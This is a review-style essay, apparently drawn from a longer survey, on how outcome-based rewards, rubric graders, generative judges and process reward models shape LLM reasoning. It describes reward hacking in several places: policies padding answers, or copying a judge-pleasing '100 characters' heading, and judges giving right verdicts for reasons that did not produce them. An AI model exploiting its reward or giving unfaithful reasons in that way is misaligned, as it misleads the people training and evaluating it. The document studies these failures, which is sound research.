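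*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning narrows for the best and largest models, contrary to an earlier report that it grows with size. The gap appears to persist in small models.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, audited four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They took 100 problems that all four versions had solved and labeled the traces without knowing which version had written them. They did not count a trace as flawed if it explicitly repaired its mistakes. Even so, 32% of the audited right answers from the version trained with an answer check (plus a small format reward) rested on unresolved errors or insufficient support. The rate across all its right answers could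 be higher, since problems that all four versions solve are likely to be easier.

In the audit, the researchers also tested a simple addition to the answer check: a bonus for each right answer based on how closely it resembled the other attempts in its group, measured by similarity of meaning and overlap in wording. They had noticed that when the policy solves a problem several times, the solution least like the others is more often flawed than the one most like them (35% against 22%). With the bonus, the flawed share was 18%. A version trained to favor unusual solutions had the highest share, 37%.

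But resemblance is only a rough guide to soundness, since even the most typical solutions were flawed 22% of the time. If most attempts share a mistake that doesn't affect the answer, the bonus reinforces it. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. It was 6.0 points in the main comparison but averaged 1.7 points over three training runs, about the same as the variation between runs.

### Rewarding the solution as well as the answer

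Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a grade for the whole solution. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric aimed at the six kinds of flaw. A rubric might require a solution to justify each step from earlier ones, or to show that its conditions are sufficient instead of testing a few cases. Gemini graded sample solutions against these rubrics, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce its grades. They then trained a new policy with that model's score as the reward, leaving the rest of the training unchanged.

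Mang and colleagues evaluated both policies on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with a measure they call Verified Pass@1024. It estimates the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem has both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini judges sound. The policy trained on answers scored 26.7%, and the one trained on rubrics scored 62.6%. Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions with more room for small slips. In the point-moving problem, for example, the rubric-trained policy proved that two rounds cancel out and then miscalculated a coordinate while checking its answer.

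The 71% figure excludes flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks, on the grounds that a rubric reward can't fix flaws its grader doesn't detect. Even among solutions that the trained grader scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% were false positives.

The human labels show a much smaller improvement. Annotators found 152 false positives among 403 right answers from the answer-trained policy, and 153 among 457 from the rubric-trained one. The rubric-trained policy therefore produced 21% more sound solutions (304 compared with 251), but about the same number of false positives, which made up 33% of its right answers compared with 38%. It also solved more of the problems, so some of its false positives may be on harder ones that the other policy failed altogether. The labels cover four attempts per problem, whereas Verified Pass@1024 requires only one sound solution in 1,024 attempts.

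Gemini was also a strict judge. Of the 388 solutions it marked as flawed, the annotators considered 93 sound. Gemini was about equally strict with both policies, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score. Mang and colleagues concede that they can't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of learning from Gemini, a much stronger model than the one they trained.

### Evidence that answer checking improves reasoning

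None of this means that answer checking makes reasoning worse. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it does the opposite. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied whether RLHF misleads raters.)

Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Answer-only training usually raises Pass@1, but with many attempts the base model often catches up with the trained model or overtakes it. Some researchers concluded from this that training adds no new reasoning and only makes existing solutions more frequent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes one way the trained model could lose its lead. On difficult questions, training can commit the policy to a wrong approach before it has sampled a rare right one.

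Wen and colleagues instead blame the measure, because Pass@K gives credit for lucky answers. The problem is severe at large K. A program guessing AIME answers at random would have a Pass@1024 of about 64%. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. In the egg example, the four solutions form six pairs. Five pairs include a right answer, so Pass@2 is 83%, but only three include the sound solution, so CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

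The researchers compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by answer checking, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning in each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the cutoff for the base model's training data. The effect was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on a benchmark with many physics problems. The judge also had to fail incomplete reasoning, so some of the gap may come from base-model solutions that skipped steps but contained no errors.

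Wen and colleagues support the result with a theorem. Let p be the share of traces that are sound, α the chance that a sound trace reaches the right answer, β the same chance for an unsound trace, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group of attempts, the average advantages are:

sound traces: (1 − p) × (α − β) / σ

unsound traces: −p × (α − β) / σ

If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning (α > β), the average advantage is positive for sound traces and negative for unsound ones. For example, one of the four egg solutions is sound, and its answer is right, so p = 1/4 and α = 1. One of the three unsound solutions also has the right answer, so β = 1/3. With σ = 1/2, the average advantage is +1 for sound traces and −1/3 for unsound ones.

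However, the −1/3 is an average of +1, −1 and −1, and the solution with the canceling errors still gets +1. Suppose training makes right answers more frequent until the two wrong solutions disappear. Sound reasoning then rises from 25% to 50% of all solutions, as the theorem predicts, but its share of the right answers stays at 50%. All the remaining solutions are right, including the unsound ones, so β has risen from 1/3 to 1, every advantage is zero and learning stops. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. They also acknowledge that if α is not greater than β, training can reinforce incorrect reasoning.

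When they reproduced the training, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward. Merely reweighting existing solutions can't explain that. A plausible explanation is that each update affects many questions at once, and a sound method helps on most of them, while errors that happen to cancel out help on few. But the rise was slow. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those right answers still had flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than soundness.

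The two sets of results are compatible because Wen and colleagues compare a trained model with its untrained base, whereas Mang and colleagues compare two ways of training. Answer checking can improve on the base model and still leave many false positives that a different reward would reduce. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) adds that the improvement comes from a change in the model's outputs, while its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors stay much the same.

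The theorem also suggests that answer checking should fail to improve reasoning on tasks where the policy can find the answer without reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 tasks and measured two properties of its traces. For causal importance, they cut each trace short at successive points, forced an immediate answer and compared its probability with the probability after the full trace. A score near zero means the policy's answer was effectively fixed before it began to reason. For sufficiency, they removed the answer from the trace and asked another model to recover it, once with the question and once without. The trace passed if both attempts gave the same answer.

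Training raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both scores ended low, training the policy to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason. In the theorem's terms, α and β are probably close to equal on such tasks, so the check gives sound reasoning almost no advantage. On matrix manipulation, for instance, traces shrank to vague plans while accuracy improved.

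These are small models, and the two scores measure faithfulness and completeness more than validity. Yu and colleagues also found that the decline is avoidable. Training on a few good worked examples before reinforcement learning raised both scores. Adding rewards for the two properties also raised them, while matching the accuracy of answer-only training.

### When a machine checks every step

Formal proof removes this kind of false positive. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects a proof that divides by x without showing that x isn't zero, or one that contains a miracle step. If the reward depends on passing this check, a policy can't earn it with an invalid proof. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

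But a valid proof may be long, unreadable or unenlightening, and some mathematicians think AI companies focus so much on solving problems that they neglect what solutions are for. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. According to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, the declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

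The signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They argue that the solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would study and simplify over years until students could learn them from a textbook. AI systems can now produce the solution directly, often in a rushed announcement with no proper write-up, so a solved problem no longer guarantees that anyone understands more. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false results could damage the conditions in which new ideas develop.

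The argument about false positives also applies to proofs. Proofs were useful evidence of understanding until machines could produce them without it, just as right answers were useful evidence of sound reasoning until training rewarded the answer alone. Unlike a false positive, which contains an error, a proof that gives no insight may be entirely correct.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of goals. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others value problems as a means to understanding. Gowers considers both attitudes legitimate and doesn't want to tell a large fraction of the profession that its temperament is wrong. He agrees, though, that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last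 Theorem and failed. An answer check would have scored the attempt 0, but it led him to discover a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials.

Two further replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no individual can absorb. On this view, verified machine proofs add to the methods mathematicians already have. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding is the goal but objects that mathematics itself has long rewarded output, since universities and journals judge people by their papers and results.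 He thinks the declaration should have pushed to change those incentives.

Sanderson (2026), who makes videos about mathematics, proposes such a change. He wants academic credit to be given for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have thought of an idea. A motivated explanation has to establish the problem before it introduces a definition, whereas a proof can open with an unexplained definition and justify it later. A motivated explanation may also begin with a wrong idea and correct it, and a trace that did this would score lower on many of the measures used to grade reasoning. Sanderson concedes that validity is not a yes-or-no matter here and that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". As a practical test, he suggests asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. He thinks the answer is usually close enough to a yes or no to be useful.

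## What reward models base their scores on

A reward model can rank two responses correctly for a bad reason, such as the better one being longer, just as a policy can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. A policy trained with that reward model can then raise its reward by writing more, even if the added text contains errors.

When a reward model outputs only a score, researchers have to infer what the score is based on by editing the input and measuring how the score changes. Generative reward models write reasons for their scores, so researchers can also compare those reasons with the ones people give.

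### Deleting the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four open reward models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All four estimate whether a mathematical solution is correct, so they are not preference reward models. The researchers collected 32 solutions to each question and scored them before and after six kinds of change. Here is how the changes would look in the egg problem, in which Ann buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 4.

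| Change | What the reward model reads |
|---|---|
| Question deleted | "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 4 = 32" |
| Question swapped | The same solution under an unrelated question |
| Numbers altered | The same solution, but Ann now buys 5 boxes of 9 eggs |
| First half of the steps cut | The question and "36 − 4 = 32" |
| Second half of the steps cut | The question and "3 × 12 = 36" |
| All steps cut | The question and the final answer, 32 |

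Of the edits Xu and colleagues tested, deleting the question generally changed reward models' scores the least. Changing the numbers in the question had a much larger effect, especially on grade-school word problems, and so did removing the second half of the solution's steps or everything but the answer. They conclude that the scores depend mostly on whether a solution is consistent, and little on understanding the problem.

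Even a good grader should react differently to these changes, so the comparison is less damaging than it sounds. If the question is changed so that Ann buys 5 boxes of 9 eggs, 32 is the wrong answer and the score should fall. The score should also fall if the solution is cut in half, because it no longer reaches an answer. Deleting the question doesn't make the solution wrong, and it removes less information than one might expect, since a solution usually repeats the numbers it needs. Someone who sees only "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 4 = 32" can still check both calculations.

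That reader can't check whether the reasoning fits the facts of the problem. "3 × 10 = 30, and 30 − 4 = 26" is equally consistent and is wrong only because Ann's boxes hold 12 eggs, not 10.

A second experiment shows more directly how much the question matters. The policy wrote several solutions to each problem and the reward model picked one (best-of-N). The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four mathematics benchmarks for two pairs of policy and reward model.

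| Input to the reward model | 7B math policy, 1.5B reward model, best of 16 | 1B general policy, 8B reward model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Full input | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Question deleted | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of the steps cut | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Second half of the steps cut | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Question swapped | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues emphasize that deleting the question reduces the math policy's gain from selection by only 0.4 points, but that gain was only 2.1 points. With the general policy, selection gained 10.4 points, and deleting the question removed 3.0 of them, as much as cutting the first half of the solution. Replacing the question with a different one eliminated the whole gain. A reward model that ignored the question would choose equally well under any question, so this one clearly uses it. Swapping the question does more harm than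 deleting it because a wrong question misleads the model.

Other reward models of similar size vary widely in what lowers their scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) also placed solutions under unrelated questions. The scores of one 7-billion-parameter model, from the Skywork family that Xu and colleagues had tested, typically fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B hardly changed. When they instead inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model lowered some scores sharply but left many others high, and the Skywork model's penalties were weaker overall.

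Rewording a solution or making it wordier usually changed either model's score by less than 0.1. *EST-PRM* (2026) found more sensitivity to form when it inserted whole redundant steps or reordered steps whose order didn't matter. In that study too, the main weakness differed from model to model.

All of these models are small and built for mathematics. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model whose score is meant to be informative at every point in a response. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the score of "It is Rome" dips at the filler words and rises sharply at "Rome". The score falls if the response continues with "GA", which places Rome in the US state of Georgia, or with "also known as The City of Love", a nickname for Paris. The score seems to depend on whether the response fits both the question and the facts, although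 one easy question is weak evidence.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) shows that a reward model can use the prompt and still fail to detect where an answer came from. A 27-billion-parameter preference reward model scored responses to problems that came with a "math book". When the prompt told the policy not to use the book, a correct response's score depended on whether the response acknowledged using it. Without that instruction, correct responses scored high either way. The reward model's only input is text, so it can't distinguish an answer the policy worked out from one it took from the book without acknowledging it.

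### Equations without the words

Another weakness of deleting part of the input as a test is that the reward model's score may change simply because the model was not trained on such inputs. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, avoided this problem by training a separate reward model for each kind of input.

They split every step of a solution into a thought and an equation. One copy of a language model was told to propose the thought in words without calculating anything, and another copy carried it out. In the egg problem, the thought might be "find how many eggs Ann bought" and the equation "3 × 12 = 36". At each step, the policy wrote five candidates and the reward model picked the best. The table shows the accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, for the stronger of two groups of reward models.

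| What the reward model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reward model | 31.2% |
| All thoughts and equations so far | 38.6% |
| All equations so far, no thoughts | 39.6% |
| Only the latest equation | 37.5% |
| Everything so far plus the next thought, before its equation | 31.0% |

Removing the words made no statistically significant difference on either of two benchmarks, with either of two base models. On MATH, the latest equation alone accounted for 6.3 of the 8.5 points gained from the full list of equations, so most of the benefit came from judging single equations and the rest from judging whether each one fitted with those before it. On easier word problems, the split was about even.

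If a reward model works equally well without the words in a reasoning trace, explaining a step probably adds little to the reward. A policy trained against that model might then be able to stop explaining its steps without changing its reward, which would make its traces harder to read.

Ma and colleagues infer from the last row of the table that reward models struggle to judge logic expressed in ordinary language. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. A thought comes before its calculation, and the training labels depended on whether the solution eventually reached the right answer, so a sound plan could get a bad label because of a later mistake. The failure also wasn't universal, since one next-thought model did as well on the easier problems as the model that read only the latest equation. The base models had 7 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the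 result may not hold for current ones.

### Same verdict, different reasons

Developers usually train a generative reward model, or judge, with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing the right one of two responses. This reward checks only the judge's final choice, and it is a particularly weak check because a judge that guesses at random is right half the time.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure whether a judge's reasons match people's. The researchers started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators compare two responses and explain their preference. They used GPT-5 to split the explanations into single points, merge duplicates and drop vague remarks, then kept 1,000 comparisons with three to seven points each.

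The judge then lists its own reasons, up to a fixed number such as five, and another language model compares the two lists. A match scores 1 if the judge identified the same problem with the same evidence, and 0 if it missed the problem or mentioned it only in general terms. Partial matches score in between. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad complaint can't cover several. The final measure is a form of recall:

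rationale consistency = average over all comparisons of (total match score / number of human points)

In one comparison, a user wants short advertisements for a product called Tips. The ads should say that playing a game in advance relieves stress, and they have a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred response B. They noted that response A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

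OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3's reasons covered every point the humans made except the one about hashtags, so it scored 3/4. o3-mini scored 0. It praised B's emoji and clear labels, and gave B credit for a heading that described its ads as "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length of either response. A policy could exploit such a judge by putting the same heading above an ad of any length.

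Across the benchmark, o3-mini and o3 were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean only that a model reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Elsewhere, the term usually refers to a model that hides its real aims.

### Rewarding the reasons

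The researchers next trained judges with two different rewards and kept everything else the same. One reward was 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The other multiplied that number by a score for the judge's reasons, so the reward was high only when the verdict was right and the reasons scored well.

The score for reasons was average precision, which gives more credit when the annotators' points appear near the top of the judge's list. Suppose the annotators made four points and the judge covers three of them. If those are its first three reasons, the score is (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. If one unmatched reason comes before them, the score is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.48.

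| | Before training | Verdict only | Reasons × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Both judges earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts throughout training. But the judge rewarded only for its verdicts gradually stopped citing specific evidence and relied more on statements such as "the code has a logical error" or "Response B is more detailed". Checking evidence takes effort and only sometimes changes the verdict, so a reward for verdicts does little to sustain it.

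The improvement was much smaller on creative writing, where a different group of annotators had supplied the reasons. There, rewarding reasons mainly prevented the decline that verdict-only training caused. Part of the gain on HelpSteer3 may therefore come from learning what its annotators tend to mention. The near disappearance of one-sided praise can also be explained by how GPT-5 split the human comments. It was instructed to keep only problems and errors, so praise rarely had anything to match.

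Better evidence comes from tests that score only the judges' verdicts. On JudgeBench, which contains difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the larger judge scored 75.7% after verdict-only training and 82.0% after training that also scored its reasons. The smaller judge's score rose from 70.0% to 79.1%. Training judges to give human-like reasons made them better at choosing the right response on problems from outside their training data.

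Wang and colleagues also used each version of the larger judge to train a policy, and tested the policies on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of demanding user requests. The creative writing score was 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the verdict-only judge and 69.1% with the other version. On the remaining requests, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%, and the error margins of the last two overlap.

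Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work. With nothing at stake in the verdict, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Multiplying the two rewards prevents this, because a wrong verdict then earns nothing however good the reasons are. (Models that grade mathematical proofs can undergo a similar check, called meta-verification, which penalizes them for inventing errors.)

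### Equal accuracy, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first compares two open judges, the specialized RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model less than half its size. They were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, *RewardBench 2* (2025) and PPE-Preference, a collection of Chatbot Arena votes from Frick and colleagues.

The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy in two separate runs, one with Qwen3-14B as the judge and one with RRM-32B. The policy received a reward of +1 when the judge rated its response above one from another model, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on outside benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

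Lai and colleagues propose that the explanation is spurious correctness, in which a judge reaches the right verdict for unsound reasons. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. Response A is sympathetic and gives its advice in bullet points, while response B is clinical. The judge correctly prefers A, but it does so because of the bullet points.

To measure this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of several annotators. The other two datasets identify only the winning response, so Gemini had to infer why it won. Gemini then identified the decisive factors in each explanation and checked whether the judge had named them. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that fail this check.

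| Dataset | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| *RewardBench 2* | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Stronger models did better. On HelpSteer3, the rate of spurious correctness was 11.7% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 20.5% for its chat version. Lai and colleagues conclude that written reasoning reduces spurious correctness, but in their results DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher rate with reasoning (29.5%) than without it (24.9%).

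The remedy, also called R-Align, resembles the Qwen group's but replaces the graded match with a yes-or-no check. The judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and a grader accepts its reasons, and 0 otherwise. Gemini would have been too expensive to run throughout training, so an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did the grading. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B as a judge and for the policy trained against each version of it.

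| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness | Average score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The policy started from an average of 53.9. Training on verdicts made the 14-billion-parameter judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse, as in the Qwen group's experiment. The pattern was less clear for an 8-billion-parameter judge, whose rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell from 45.8% to 44.6%. R-Align lowered that rate to 34.6%.

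With the 14-billion-parameter R-Align judge, the policy improved by 13 to 34 points on three benchmarks of general conversation but lost up to 1.4 points on each of the other five, which cover mathematics, science, coding and precise instructions. R-Align seems to limit the damage that preference training can do to other skills. On the 2025 AIME problems, the policy's score fell from 67.6% to 64.8% with the verdict-only judge, but only to 67.2% with R-Align. With the smaller R-Align judge, however, its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 32.0% to 26.9%, a larger drop than with verdict-only training.

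### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Lai and colleagues compared seven judges, including these, with the policies trained using them. A judge's accuracy correlated only weakly with its policy's average score, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the dataset. The share of comparisons in which the judge gave both the right verdict and acceptable reasons correlated much more strongly with that score, at 0.92 to 0.96.

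The contrast between accuracy and the stricter measure depends heavily on RRM-32B. Among the other six judges, accuracy correlates with the policy's score at about 0.65 to 0.81, and the stricter measure at about 0.81 to 0.92. All six are versions of two related models, so even these figures are weak evidence about judges in general. The stricter measure still does better, and it would have flagged the one judge that failed badly, but the results don't show that accuracy is nearly useless.

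Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the question on a larger scale. (This is a third team whose first author is named Wen.) They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base, after reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. One model then served as the true measure of quality and another as the reward, which allowed 90 combinations. They compared the reward model's accuracy with the share of the possible improvement that the policy achieved:

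share achieved = (true score after training − true score before) / (true score after training on the true measure − true score before)

The rank correlation was 0.75 with best-of-N selection and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. So accuracy is informative, but reward models with almost the same accuracy could produce quite different policies.

Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed, with standard deviations s and n. Each extra point of score then corresponds, on average, to s² / (s² + n²) extra points of true quality. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of quality. If it ranks 90% of pairs correctly, each extra point of score corresponds to about 0.9 points of quality.

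Noise of this kind can't explain why true quality fell as optimization continued in some of the combinations that Wen and colleagues tested. If all errors were like this, accuracy would be enough to predict how much of the reward was real, and more reward would always mean higher quality on average. An error tied to a feature of the text can lower quality, because the policy can produce more of that feature. A preference for bullet points, for example, might barely lower a judge's accuracy on existing responses and still change everything a policy writes. Reversing labels at random mostly creates noise, so the link between accuracy and policy quality may be weaker for real reward models, whose errors are more systematic.

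How developers measure a reward model's accuracy also affects how well it predicts the trained policy's performance. Wen and colleagues found that comparing more than two responses to each prompt usually improved the prediction. For reinforcement learning, the most useful test was whether the reward model could tell excellent responses from average ones, because a trained policy writes few bad ones. The review *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict the policy's performance better than its average results do.

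*RewardBench 2* is more favorable, reporting that its accuracy scores correlate highly with later performance. According to Lai and colleagues, *RewardBench 2* found this high correlation for best-of-N but often not for reinforcement learning. This fits the difference between 0.75 and 0.61, since best-of-N can only choose among responses the policy already writes.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how scores compare across prompts. A reward model could score every response to one prompt too high and still rank those responses perfectly. But if developers use the scores to select training data from many prompts, they will choose that prompt's responses over better responses to other prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) trained pairs of small reward models on rated responses, with only one model in each pair trained to match each prompt's average rating. At the larger size,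 the model without that target was slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each model was used to select the top 30% of all responses, the ones selected with that model were 0.12 points less helpful on a scale from 0 to 4. The problem doesn't arise in training like *DeepSeekMath*'s, which subtracts the average reward for each question.

Testing the trained policy directly takes more resources and can still miss mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that if both the training data and the final evaluation rely on people's approval, the same mistakes can go unnoticed in both.

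### What a match with the reference reasons proves

Annotators don't write down every good reason, and a list made from their comments contains even fewer. In one HelpSteer3 conversation, a user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. An annotator remarked that Hurd's first name was Douglas. GPT-5, acting as a judge, likewise faulted the weaker response for turning to Geoffrey Howe, another minister, without mentioning Douglas Hurd. GPT-5's reason matched nothing on the list, because the step that split the comments into separate reasons had discarded the annotator's remark as extraneous.

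GPT-5 still got full marks on that comparison, since it also made all three points on the list and recall doesn't penalize extra reasons. Training uses average precision instead, so putting a valid but unlisted reason first can reduce the reward from 0.75 to 0.48, the same as putting an irrelevant one first.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning may support the same verdict, but say this matters little in practice because advanced models rarely fail their check. If the references omitted many valid reasons, they argue, these models would fail more often.

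The reply is partly convincing, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic also do well. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and graded the matches, and it also had the lowest spurious correctness of all the models tested, at 5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%. On PPE-Preference, it chose the right response less often than Qwen3-14B did (62.7% against 65.2%), yet its reasons almost always passed. One would expect this when Gemini grades its own explanations against references it wrote. People checked the grading on only 53 comparisons, all with Qwen3-14B as the judge. They mostly agreed with Gemini, but they used the same reference explanations, so the check didn't test whether those were right.

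The references are least reliable where Gemini was told only which response won. Chatbot Arena users favor long, formatted responses, so some of the votes in PPE-Preference probably depended on formatting. Gemini was instructed to look first for material differences such as accuracy, and would tend to give one of those as the reason instead. A judge that correctly attributed a vote to bullet points could then fail the check. A judge should give the voters' real reasons if the aim is to predict people's preferences, but better reasons if the aim is to improve on them.

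Wang and colleagues' results depend less on a single model. Their reference points came from people, and replacing the model that matches the reasons hardly changed the scores. But this result shows only that the matching is stable. Human reasons can contain the same biases as human choices, and a judge rewarded for repeating those reasons will learn the biases too.

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ in size and training as well as in their reasons, so their opposite effects on the policy don't establish that spurious correctness was responsible. The experiments that trained the same judge with two rewards provide stronger causal evidence, and two separate teams obtained similar results. But the judge with the richer reward also received extra information, from annotators' comments in one case and largely from Gemini in the other. Some of its advantage may therefore come from learning more about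 each comparison rather than from having to justify its verdict.

Finally, a judge's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict. It could choose a response for its bullet points and then write about empathy. When only the reasons earned a reward, some verdicts contradicted them, which shows that a verdict need not follow from the written reasons. A more direct test is to change the input, as was done with score-only models. If a judge chose the sympathetic response for its sympathy, removing the bullet points without changing the words should not change the verdict.

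## Process reward models: how steps are labelled and scored

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines it as a model that takes the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and outputs the probability that the current step is correct. The usual alternative is an outcome reward model (ORM), which takes a whole solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is right. An ORM needs an answer key only during training, so unlike an answer check, it can also rank solutions to new problems without an answer key.

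An answer check gives full reward to "3 × 12 = 38, and 38 − 4 = 32" because the two errors cancel. A PRM could in principle catch these errors, but whether it catches them depends on what its scores mean, which varies between PRMs.

### Three meanings of a step score

A step's score can estimate correctness, meaning whether the step is right given the question and the earlier steps. It can instead estimate value, the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, or progress, how much the step changes that chance.

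Suppose a policy solves the egg problem 75% of the time. Here is how four possible first steps might score, with invented numbers.

| First step | Correct? | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Each box holds 12 eggs" | Yes | 0.75 | 0 |
| "3 × 12 = 36" | Yes | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| "3 × 12 = 38" | No | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| "Egg problems always have the answer 32" | No | 0.98 | +0.23 |

Restating the question is correct but makes no progress. The false multiplication still has some value, because the policy may fix the mistake later or make another that cancels it. The last step is nonsense, but it scores highest on both value and progress because it makes the right answer almost certain. Value and progress are defined by the final answer, so they can reward the same unsound reasoning as an answer check. They also depend on which model continues the solution, since a stronger model can recover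 from worse steps.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers use the term PRM both for models of correctness and for models of value. They also note that correctness can become ambiguous after the first mistake. If a solution has already claimed that 3 × 12 = 38, the step "38 − 4 = 34" is a valid subtraction from a wrong number. Many datasets therefore record only where the first mistake occurs.

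### Human labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of process-based and outcome-based feedback, and it used grade-school math problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or if the right solution could no longer be reached without undoing it. This definition combines a step's correctness with something close to its value, meaning the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. The final dataset had 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions.

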